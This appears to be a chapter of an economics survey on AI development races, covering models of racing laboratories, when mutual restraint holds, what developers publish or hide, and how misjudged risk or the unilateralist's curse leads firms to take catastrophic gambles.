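Its own system carries only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the extra danger it creates is V/N. It also receives its money a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. Finally, it has a better chance of winning the commercial prize that goes to one laboratory. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. When the laboratories are level, a head start raises its chance of winning at a rate of κ(N − 1)/N² per month. Relative to what it already expects to earn, winning for certain would be worth Nπ, where π is the prize's share of everything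 the industry has at stake. The better odds are therefore worth κ(N − 1)π/N. The laboratory stops where the extra danger equals the two gains:

$$\frac{V}{N}=r+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The right-hand side is the minimum reduction in hazard for which a racing laboratory would accept another month of delay. Under a common rule that binds every laboratory, no laboratory's odds of winning change and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so the minimum is just r.

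Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. This makes the racing hurdle about 8.3% a month (0.75% plus 7.5%), 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, if being early did not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
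| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the laboratories' own joint payoff and ignores harm to anyone else, so even purely selfish laboratories would want a takeoff almost four times as long as the one that racing produces. They cannot achieve this by acting individually. If a single laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

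Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but accepted no limit on speed. If such audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. More safety research would make speed less dangerous, so racing laboratories would put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capabilities. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

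A fall of 21 points is still worthwhile, and Gan probably understates how hard the offsetting speed-up would be. The laboratories' payoffs exclude revenue from customers, so they lose nothing by diverting computing power from customers to research, whereas a real company would lose sales. On the other hand, the accord does not oblige companies to spend 25% on safety.

The calibration determines many of these numbers. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that racing laboratories spend 50% on research. The first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. This choice of κ also makes the prize a large part of the hurdle, because discounting and the shared hazard cannot explain a 50% share on their own.

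If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If the chance is below roughly 12%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push laboratories past the 50% share. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the risk at full speed. No value of κ fits if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, either. Halving κ with everything else unchanged reduces the racing laboratories' risk from 75% to 49%.

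Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in every case Gan reports. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the 75% figure is an input, not a finding.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In both models, fear of catastrophe gives firms a reason to slow down. Tan, in a paper that first appeared in December 2025, concludes instead that a larger potential catastrophe does not slow the race and only widens what he calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a technology even though they expect to lose from it.

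Two players are deciding whether to deploy an AI system worth V. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability q. If it goes wrong, both players lose D. If it goes well, the player who waited (the follower) gets a share S of the value and the one who deployed (the leader) gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

$$\text{Leader}=(1-S)qV-(1-q)D-I$$

$$\text{Follower}=SqV-(1-q)D$$

Each player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the other player's. Both payoffs include the term (1 − q)D, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the preference does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

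Suppose V is 50, q is 80%, I is 10, D is 400 and the winner takes everything. The leader expects to lose 50 and the follower expects to lose 80, so each player wants to deploy first. If D doubles to 800, their expected losses rise to 130 and 160, but leading is still better than following by 30. A player with no rival would refuse to deploy in either case, because the system would have to be worth at least 112.5 with the smaller catastrophe and 212.5 with the larger.

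Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back its missiles survives as long as its enemy does the same, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In his AI race, waiting does not protect a player, because its rival deploys instead, which is just as dangerous.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, which is worth 0 to both. If each player believed that its rival would hold back for as long as it did, it would compare −50 with 0, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has a stable equilibrium of restraint when the catastrophe is severe enough. He replies that their players choose before the race starts, while his are already in it and must expect each other to accelerate. He also accepts that a leader that could verify its rival was far from deployment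 would again weigh the full loss from a catastrophe.

Tan assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with time spent on safety research, but he uses the same q for leading and following. If the rival deployed a year later, after another year of research, the follower would face less danger than the leader, and D would no longer cancel.

Changing the payoffs can also prevent the cancellation. Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, secured by money deposited in advance. The liability would have to equal twice D to make the leader as cautious as both players would jointly want, and he concedes that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize works without collateral, but in the example the follower would have to receive 47% of the prize.

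### Whether stopping lowers the hazard

A small example reproduces most of this disagreement. Two firms are each worth 100 if they hold back and 108 if they advance, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. We can keep the firms equally rational and change only how the danger arises.

| How the danger arises | Rival holds back: hold back or advance | Rival advances: hold back or advance | What rational firms do |
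|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm that advances adds a separate 10% risk | 100 or 97.2 | 90 or 87.5 | Both hold back |
| The risk is 10% if either or both advance | 100 or 97.2 | 90 or 97.2 | Both hold back, or both advance |
| The same, but the rival is certain to advance | Cannot happen | 90 or 97.2 | Advance |

If each firm adds its own risk, holding back always makes a firm safer, and in this example the extra safety is worth more than the 8 it gives up. If the risk depends only on the most advanced system, holding back makes a firm safer only when its rival also holds back.

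The last row describes Tan's players. If the risk there rises from 10% to 90%, the firm can expect 10 from holding back and 10.8 from advancing, so it still advances. The same change in the middle row makes mutual restraint much more attractive, because a firm whose rival holds back can now expect 100 from holding back too and only 10.8 from advancing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms resemble those in the middle row, since the leader's capability determines the danger and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

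Gan's laboratories are closer to the top row, because each one's research contributes to the hazard. They race anyway, because the reward for being early outweighs the part of the danger they could remove by holding back. The firms in the example would also race if advancing raised their worth to 125, because a firm with a cautious rival would then get 112.5 from advancing and 100 from holding back. A developer may therefore gain more by advancing even when holding back would reduce the danger.

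Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a version of the middle row in which many players each choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more competitive, and the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the chance of catastrophe. When several players are equally reckless, one that tightens its restrictions falls behind without making anyone safer, so maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria may exist, but only if the player that values winning most would not gain by loosening its restrictions, since it has the strongest incentive to do so.

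The effect of adding competitors also depends on whether developers' risks add up or the most reckless developer determines the risk for all. In Gan's main version, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four, partly because each laboratory carries a smaller share of the hazard. In Polborn's model, a player that breaks away from a common standard raises the danger for everyone, itself included, by the full amount. Extra rivals only reduce its gain from doing so, which is proportional to (N − 1)/N² with N players, or 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five. When the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, two rivals are the most dangerous number. A policy of reducing the number of developers could therefore help or hurt, depending on how their risks combine.

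Even a pause by every developer would help only if the technology became safer in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whether or not the firms advance their technology. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes from research that continues while capability work slows. If that research taught the laboratories nothing, delay would only keep them exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. A developer that believes safety research needs the newest systems to study may therefore rationally keep going, even if it could trust all its rivals to stop.

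The argument for restraint changes when the players are countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

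For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how to build the technology, the formulas give cutoffs of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. Between the cutoffs, both may race or both may pause, depending on trust. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. In this model, a lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning.

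Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly regard the catastrophe as a serious harm, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows more concern, but it does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning, which we need to know to apply the cutoffs.

A state that values its own survival could put C well above 1.6, but a profit-maximising firm could not, because the most it can lose is its future profit. If losing the race would also leave the firm with nothing, a catastrophe is no worse for it than defeat, and C is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, a mutual pause between two firms would then be stable only if the loser kept at least about 61% of what the winner gets. A pause could therefore be in the interest of two states but not of the firms inside them, and the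 states would then have to impose it.

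## What rational developers would reveal and what they would hide

Developers also choose how much of their work rivals can see, and this affects how fast they all develop the technology. A profit-maximising developer reveals something if it gains more than it loses by doing so. The balance of gains and losses can differ for model weights, research findings, safety research and the developer's level of capability.

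### Why firms give valuable things away

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) admit that economists find it "initially startling" when programmers and companies write software and share the code freely. They looked at four projects, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, and found that standard economics could explain much of this behaviour. One explanation is career concerns. Code that anyone can inspect shows future employers how good the programmer is, so unpaid work can lead to better jobs. Lerner and Tirole note that the media like to portray open-source programmers as wanting to help mankind, while many advocates of open source put little emphasis on that motive.

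The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI laboratories in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open. Suppose a laboratory employs 200 researchers at $500,000 each, and they would accept 10% less for the right to publish. Publishing then saves the laboratory $10 million a year, and it should publish if its rivals' use of the findings costs it less than that. The laboratory can still patent what it publishes.

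A firm may also give one product away to sell another. Bostrom's example is a software company that charges nothing for its program and earns money from consulting and technical support, which it is well placed to provide because it wrote the program. Similarly, a company that rents out computing power might release a model that needs a lot of it. If selling access to the model would earn the company 20, but releasing it for free would add 30 in profit from computing, the company should release it even though rivals can use it too.

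Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, observe that firms that use a technology often reveal their inventions openly to competitors and manufacturers. A manufacturer can then refine the invention and sell it to everybody, including the inventor's competitors. Suppose a laboratory designs a better cooling system for its computers, worth 10 to it. If it shows the design to a supplier, the supplier's refined version is worth 14 to the laboratory, but rivals buy it too, which costs the laboratory 3. Revealing the design therefore leaves the laboratory with 11, compared with 10 if it keeps the design secret.

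Other considerations reduce what a firm loses by being open, but don't give it a reason to be open. Copying takes time, so a firm that publishes a discovery may still have it to itself for a while. Firms also do research partly to maintain what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability of their staff to understand and use other people's discoveries. Such research is worth doing even if the firm can't keep the results to itself.

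The main reason to hide a discovery is that rivals will copy it. If a firm spends 50 on finding a method that saves it 80, it makes 30. If its rivals copy the method immediately and competition forces them all to pass the saving on to customers, the firm loses 50. Society still gains 80 at a cost of 50, but a firm that expected this outcome would not do the research.

Bostrom distinguishes between a firm that decides to be more open and a rule that makes every firm more open. The firm's own decision probably speeds up progress, because others can build on its work. A general rule also removes some of the reward for doing research. It might still speed up progress by reducing duplicated work and patent disputes, and Bostrom does not think economics can settle in general which effect is larger.

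### Short-run benefits and a closer race

Bostrom concludes that in the short run almost any increase in openness is good for society. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so releasing it spreads the benefits at very little cost. He is much less confident about the long run, when developers may be close to building systems far more capable than people.

Bostrom's main worry is that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mostly in their computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work and still be first, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead by doing it. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system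 slower or less capable. A large group of close competitors will also probably include someone willing to go ahead without the safety work.

Bostrom asks what is good for the world and deliberately leaves out most of the private advantages and disadvantages of openness for a developer. Suppose a profit-maximising leader is eight months ahead and success would be worth 100 to it. If it keeps its findings secret, it can spend six months on safety work and still launch first. If it publishes them, its lead shrinks to four months. It can then either skip the safety work, with a 30% chance of catastrophe and an expected payoff of 70, or do the work, come second and earn perhaps 40. Publishing therefore lowers its expected payoff by 30, and it would need to gain at least that much from recruitment or outside contributions to make up the loss. In this example, the firm's interest in its own survival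 gives it an extra reason for secrecy.

A developer that is behind has no lead to protect. Its publications might help several other followers catch up with the leader, which would make it harder for the leader to pause. The trailing developer would consider this extra danger only to the extent that it threatened its own profits.

A smaller lead can substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. In the race between fully informed teams in the previous section, a lead of 0.3 gave a 70% chance of catastrophe. If publication halved that lead, the chance would rise to 85%.

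A developer may be able to avoid this cost by being open early and secretive later. Findings it publishes long before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then even if it had kept them secret. A rational developer would therefore publish while this gave its rivals little help, and stop once its findings became valuable enough to them. For example, if openness is worth 2 a year in easier recruitment, and the cost of helping rivals starts at 1 a year and rises by 0.5 each year, the developer would stop publishing after about two years.

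Bostrom points out that a developer that can stop publishing when secrecy becomes profitable loses one benefit of openness. Rivals have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the gains from a technology, whoever builds it first. But they will believe a promise to share only if the developer cannot easily back out of it. Its openness today does not reassure them if they know it will stop publishing once that is more profitable.

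### Leaders and followers

The game-theoretic model by Mladenovic and colleagues shows which competitors would open their systems. A team that opens its system gains from bug fixes, extensions, recruitment and reputation. If μ is a team's scientific progress, each team i maximises its lead over its best rival, or minimises the gap if it is behind:

$$u_i=\mu_i-\max_{j\neq i}\mu_j$$

The earlier rule, that a team opens its system if it gains more than its top rival does, holds as long as the top rival stays the same.

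Suppose three firms are at positions 10, 9 and 4. If the last firm opened its system, it would gain 1 and each rival would gain 0.5. Its gap to the leader would shrink from 6 to 5.5, so it opens. If the leader opened its system, it would also gain 1, but each rival would gain 1.5. Its lead over the second firm would shrink from 1 to 0.5, so it stays closed.

The last firm opens its system partly because doing so gives the leader only 0.5. If it gave the leader 1.5, the last firm's gap would grow to 6.5 and it would stay closed too. Mladenovic and colleagues argue that a small effect is reasonable to expect, because a leader far ahead has little to learn from a weak rival. This is plausible for most findings, although a weak firm can occasionally discover something the leader has missed. The argument also suggests that a follower that opens its systems today will close them if it catches up,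 since its work will then be more useful to the leader.

A firm may also open only part of its system, for example by releasing the weights but keeping the training data secret. In the version of the model that allows this, partial openness is sometimes the firm's best choice. Suppose the leader is at 10, with rivals at 9 and 8.8. Full openness would add 1 to the leader's position, 0.5 to the nearer rival's and 1.5 to the other's. At first the leader's lead grows, because it gains more than the nearer rival does. When the system is one-fifth open, the other rival catches up with the nearer one, and because it gains faster than the leader, any further openness would shrink the lead. The leader therefore stops at one-fifth, with a lead of 1.1 instead of 1.

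Mladenovic and colleagues define social welfare as total progress. By that measure, the leader in the three-firm example should open its system, which would add 1 to its own position and 1.5 to each rival's, or 4 in total. It refuses because 1.5 of that would go to the second firm.

These teams maximise relative progress, but a firm that maximises profit might choose differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit depends twice as strongly on its own capability as on its rival's. If the leader and the second firm were the only two in the market and earned profits this way, opening the system would halve the leader's lead but multiply its profit by e^(2 × 1 − 1.5), or about 1.65. A profit-maximising leader stays closed only if opening would give its rival more than twice as much progress as it would give the leader.

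The model also has no term for catastrophe. Mladenovic and colleagues mention that people might misuse powerful open systems, but this risk does not affect their teams' choices. Suppose that the firm worth 100 could raise its worth to 105 by releasing its weights, but with a chance p that somebody uses the system to cause a catastrophe that leaves the firm worth nothing. The firm releases the weights if p is below about 4.8%. If society gains 5 from the release and would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the firm should release them only if p is below 0.05%. A rational developer can therefore be far too open as well as too secretive.

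### If everyone published everything

Bostrom worries that openness would intensify a race, but Gan finds that complete openness would end it. In Gan's model, "open source" means that every laboratory publishes every finding about capabilities immediately. The laboratories then all work from the same findings and reach each level of capability at the same time.

The following example shows why they slow down. Three laboratories each use 50% of their computing power for capability research. One is considering enough extra research to reach the technology a month sooner if it kept the results private. The gains and losses below are percentages of that laboratory's expected earnings.

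| | Private findings | Published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Time the laboratory saves | 1 month | one-third of a month |
| Gain from earlier income | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Gain from better odds of winning the prize | 2.5% | 0 |
| Loss from extra hazard | 2.75% | 2.75% |

With private findings, the gains equal the loss, so the laboratory has no reason to change its pace. With published findings, the same research moves all three laboratories forward by a third of a month. It does not improve the laboratory's odds, because nobody gets ahead, and it brings less of a gain from earlier income. The extra hazard is the same in both cases, so the laboratory cuts its research. With N laboratories, it stops cutting when

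$$\frac{V}{N}=\frac{r}{N}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=r$$

where V is the value of a month and r the discount rate, as before. This is the condition for the common rule in the previous section, so the chance of catastrophe again falls to 6%, this time without any rule on speed.

An old objection to openness is that firms do less research if they cannot keep the results. For most technologies, this is a drawback. In Gan's model, however, the private reward makes laboratories go faster than is good even for themselves, so openness helps them by removing that reward.

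Bostrom and Gan reach opposite conclusions because they consider different degrees of openness. Complete openness removes the reward for speed, but partial openness can increase it. If laboratories publish most of their work but keep the final steps private, they start those steps almost level, and a small private advantage can decide who wins. In Gan's formula for the contest, applied to two laboratories, an extra month of head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points if the two are level, but by only about 0.9 points if it is already two years ahead.

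Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short of his ideal. The first is delay. If a laboratory's findings reach its two rivals three months late, the laboratory can be three months ahead of them, which raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 38%. A one-year delay would raise it to 55%.

Laboratories might also keep some research private. At the slow pace that full publication produces, a laboratory with a secret one-month head start would gain about 2.75% from earlier income and better odds, and lose only about 0.08% from extra hazard. Laboratories would therefore be strongly tempted to withhold findings just when publication is working well. Gan's proposition describes what laboratories would do if they all published. He does not claim that they would choose to publish or that the arrangement would enforce itself.

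Even if a national rule led all of a country's laboratories to publish, foreign laboratories could read their findings without publishing anything in return. They would then have both the shared findings and their own secret work. Sharing findings only within the country would avoid this, but it would require some way to keep foreign laboratories from seeing them.

Gan also treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI and leaves out misuse, which published findings might make easier. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, publication would still reduce the total risk by slowing developers down, unless it added a separate chance of catastrophic misuse above about 73%. If racing carries a 25% chance, the threshold is about 22%. These thresholds are high, but they assume that publication is complete and immediate. If it were partial and slowed nobody down, any added chance of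 misuse would increase the total risk.

A binding agreement to publish would more than triple the expected earnings of each of the three laboratories. Gan's payoff formula, which multiplies the chance of survival by a discount for the waiting time, gives about 0.24 for the race and 0.79 for the slower path. But each laboratory would earn still more if the others published and it did not.

### Sharing safety research

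A profit-maximising developer has a selfish reason to give safety research away, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would destroy its profits too. Suppose a firm would be worth 100 if its rival's system were safe, but the system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the firm's expected value is 90. Giving the rival a method that halves the risk would raise that value to 95. The firm should therefore share the method unless it would also improve the rival's product enough to cost the firm more than 5.

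That exception may be important, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes customers willing to pay more for it. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much about other things. A profit-maximising firm would find it easiest to share methods that reduce the danger without making anybody's product more attractive.

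As with the safety audits in the previous section, rivals may respond to better safety research by going faster. In one of Gan's calculations, each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge than before. If the laboratories kept the same pace, this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%, losing about a quarter of the improvement. A developer that shares its safety research should expect rivals to speed up somewhat, but in Gan's example sharing still leaves everybody safer.

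Outside researchers can contribute to safety only if they have something to study. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may be especially useful because people deceive themselves more easily about the safety of what they are building than about its capabilities, which are easier to test. A rational developer is assumed to know the risk already, so it would gain only the outsiders' labour and ideas. It would therefore give them less access than a developer that doubted its own judgement.

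### Hiding how far you have got

According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether two rivals can hold each other back may depend only on whether firms disclose how capable their internal systems are.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm deploys a new system only after a fixed lag, L. Until then, the system earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. The firms tacitly agree to pace and, as before, each threatens to race forever if it discovers that the other has sped up.

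If one firm cheats by developing at full speed, its rival doesn't notice for a time L and keeps pace with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. By the time the rival starts racing, the cheating firm is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival can never close this gap because both firms are now going at full speed, so a longer lag gives the cheating firm a larger permanent lead.

For a constant hazard λ, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the payoff from cheating simplifies to

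$$B(L)=\frac{1-x}{r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda}+\frac{x}{r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda},\qquad x=e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)L}$$

The first fraction is what the cheat earns before its rival reacts, and the second is what it earns afterwards. With the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2), pacing for ever is worth 0.4.

At a hazard of 0.7, the payoff from cheating becomes (1 − x)/2.2 + x/2.7. The cheat gets 0.370 if the rival reacts at once (x = 1), which is less than the 0.4 from keeping the agreement, and 0.455 if the rival never reacts (x = 0). A lag of 0.1 gives 0.387 and a lag of 0.5 gives 0.427. Once the lag exceeds about 0.20, each firm would gain by cheating, so the agreement cannot last.

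| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

A greater danger makes cheating less attractive, so the firms can tolerate more secrecy. Disclosure of internal capabilities matters only for hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, the range in which racing and pacing were both equilibria in the previous section.

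The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If the unit were ten years, the discount rate would be 30% a year, and a hazard of 0.7 would mean about 7% a year. The longest lag would then be two years, or about six years if the hazard were 9% a year. With a shorter unit, the annual rates would be higher and the lags shorter, so we cannot use these figures to estimate how many months of secrecy real developers could tolerate.

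The result also assumes that a system is harmless until the firm deploys it. If undeployed systems could cause a catastrophe, a firm that cheated would face the extra danger before it earned anything from its faster progress. This would make cheating less attractive, so pacing could survive a somewhat longer lag.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous when teams choose once and cannot react to each other. This need not contradict the case for disclosure, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can use the same information to punish cheating. Even then, disclosure does not guarantee restraint, since racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

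Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the lag is 0.5. Each firm knows that the other would gain by cheating, so neither paces. If they race from the start, each gets 0.370. If both could reveal their internal progress immediately, they could pace and each get 0.4, about 8% more. But a firm that could hide its progress from a trusting rival would get 0.427, so each firm would most like to see its rival's capabilities while concealing its own.

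One firm cannot solve this by disclosing its capabilities if its rival does not. The rival still has the full lag in which to cheat, and the open firm knows this. A rational developer might therefore keep its capabilities secret while supporting a rule that makes every firm disclose them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit themselves by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. An evaluator could report how capable each firm's internal systems were without revealing technical secrets that rivals could copy.

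Disclosure might still hurt a developer. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would show a government when and where to intervene if it wanted control of a leading AI project. In the example, a firm would prefer to race in secret if it expected this risk to reduce the value of pacing by more than about 7%.

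## Developers that misjudge the risk

A developer may care only about profit and still behave differently from the firms described so far, because it does not know the hazard or reasons poorly about it. Its estimate may be uncertain but right on average. Its managers may be optimists. Where any one of several developers can take a dangerous step, the one with the most optimistic estimate may decide for all of them. Some developers may never estimate the hazard, because they follow a rule of thumb such as copying the most successful rival.

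### Honest uncertainty

Suppose the firm worth 100 thinks the chance of catastrophe from its step is either 2% or 30%, with equal odds. The average is 16%, so the step is worth 0.84 × 125, or 105, and the firm takes it. If the true figure is 30%, the firm has made a bad bet even though its reasoning was sound. For a single decision, we can replace the true hazard with the firm's average estimate and leave the rest of the theory unchanged.

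When a hazard lasts many years, we can't treat a firm that is unsure of its size as if it knew the average. A firm that earns 5 a year is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5%. Suppose it could raise its earnings to 8 a year by accepting a permanent yearly hazard that would end those earnings. If it knows that the hazard is 5%, the plan is worth 8/0.10, or 80, and it refuses. If it thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the plan is worth 160 in the safe case and 53 in the dangerous one. The average is 107, so it accepts. The average hazard is 5% both times, but the unsure firm values the plan more because most of its expected profit comes from the safe case.

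A firm that is unsure of its risk also has a reason to investigate. Suppose the firm worth 100 could learn before acting whether its risk was 2% or 30%. It would take the step only at 2%, and its expected worth would rise from 105 to 111. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about 6 for the answer, while a firm that treats its best guess as a fact would pay nothing.

### Optimistic managers

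Much of the evidence that chief executives are too optimistic comes from how they handle their own money. American companies pay them partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a price set when the options are granted. An option typically lasts ten years, and the executive usually has to wait no more than four years to exercise it. His wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, and he is not allowed to sell the options or bet against the shares. A rational executive who dislikes risk should therefore exercise the options well before they expire and invest the money elsewhere.

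*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) reviews a test that relies on this reasoning. The test counts an executive as overconfident if he ever held an option into its final year when the shares were already worth at least 40% more than he would have to pay for them. About 20% of chief executives met this condition in a sample of very large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% did in later data. The increase may mean little, because companies granted far more options in the later period, which gave executives more chances to meet the condition.

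An executive who holds his stock options may know good news that the market doesn't, though Malmendier and Tate argue that this does not explain their results. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) compared the option-based measure of overconfidence with detailed assessments of executives' personalities, and found that it picked out people with the traits of overconfidence but also people of lower ability.

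The measure does predict how companies invest. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) found that investment by overconfident executives rises and falls more with the company's cash flow, especially in firms that depend on selling shares to raise money. The difference is statistically significant but could still be modest. Kaplan and colleagues still find greater sensitivity to cash flow after allowing for ability.

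An executive who overestimates returns can invest too little as well as too much. Suppose a project costs 100 and will return 95, but he expects 110. If the company has the cash, he goes ahead and it loses 5. Now suppose another project costs 100 and will return 115, and he expects 130. This time the company has no cash and would have to sell shares to fund the project. He thinks shares that would sell for 100 are worth 150, so he turns down a good project.

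An AI developer that depends on outside money might therefore slow down because its chief executive is more optimistic than its investors. If they share his optimism, the shares don't look underpriced to him, and he can sell as many as he needs.

Whether such errors carry over to catastrophic risk depends on what exactly the manager overrates. The firm worth 100 compares what it has now with what it would have after a successful step:

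| What the manager believes | Highest true risk he accepts |
|---|---|
| The truth: 100 now, 125 after the step | 20% |
| The step is worth more than it is: 100 now, 150 after | 33% |
| Everything is worth half as much again: 150 now, 187.5 after | 20% |
| The existing business is worth more than it is: 150 now, 175 after | 14% |
| The values are right, but the risk is half what it really is | 40% |

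A manager who overrates his existing business is more careful than a rational one, because he thinks he has more to lose. Holding on to stock options shows optimism about the company's shares, which could come from either the existing business or its next step. It does not show that the manager underrates the danger of an accident. The same managers may well underrate it, but showing that requires separate evidence.

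A developer that underrates the hazard can lead rivals that judge it correctly to race too. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing a hazard of 0.9 can either race or pace, and pacing for ever is worth 0.4 to each. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.45. It then thinks racing is worth 0.408, so it races. Its rival knows the true hazard but races too, because even at 0.9 a firm does better to race than to hold back alone. Both end up with 0.345 instead of 0.4.

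### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can take too many risks even if none of them is biased. Suppose the step considered by the firm worth 100 has a true 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking it would lower the firm's expected worth to 94, so a firm that knew the true risk would not take the step.

Now suppose there are five such firms, and any of them can take the step. None knows the true chance, so each makes an independent estimate. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A firm goes ahead if its estimate is below 20%, which means the estimate must be more than one standard deviation too low. A single firm goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

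Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect. If V is the true value of a step, N the number of agents who could take it, and F(x) the probability that an agent's error is below x, the chance that somebody takes a step with a negative value is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

With V one standard deviation below zero, P is 16% for one agent, 29% for two, 58% for five and 82% for ten. The average of five estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above it, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead. The developers in this example are unbiased, so training them to be less biased would not help.

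If the five can pool what they know or agree on who decides, the effect shrinks or disappears. The same assumptions give these chances that the harmful step goes ahead:

| How the five developers decide | Chance that they take the step |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% |

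Developers can also correct for the effect without talking to each other. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overrated the goods, so a sensible bidder offers less than his estimate. Similarly, a developer can ask what the step is likely to be worth, assuming everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for the case where the true values of steps are spread around zero as widely as the estimates are spread around the true value. Each of four agents should then act only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. Four agents who follow this rule take our harmful step 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they don't.

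These remedies all work only if the developers' errors are at least partly independent. If five developers rely on the same faulty safety test, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce the error. But they will all go ahead or all hold back, so the chance of a mistake stays at 16% however many developers there are.

The remedies also suit agents who want the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and does not care who takes the step. A profit-seeking developer does care, because a rival may win the market if the developer defers and the step turns out to be safe. It may also have a reason to lie. A developer that privately puts the risk at 10% could report 40%, hoping that the others will hold back while it goes ahead.

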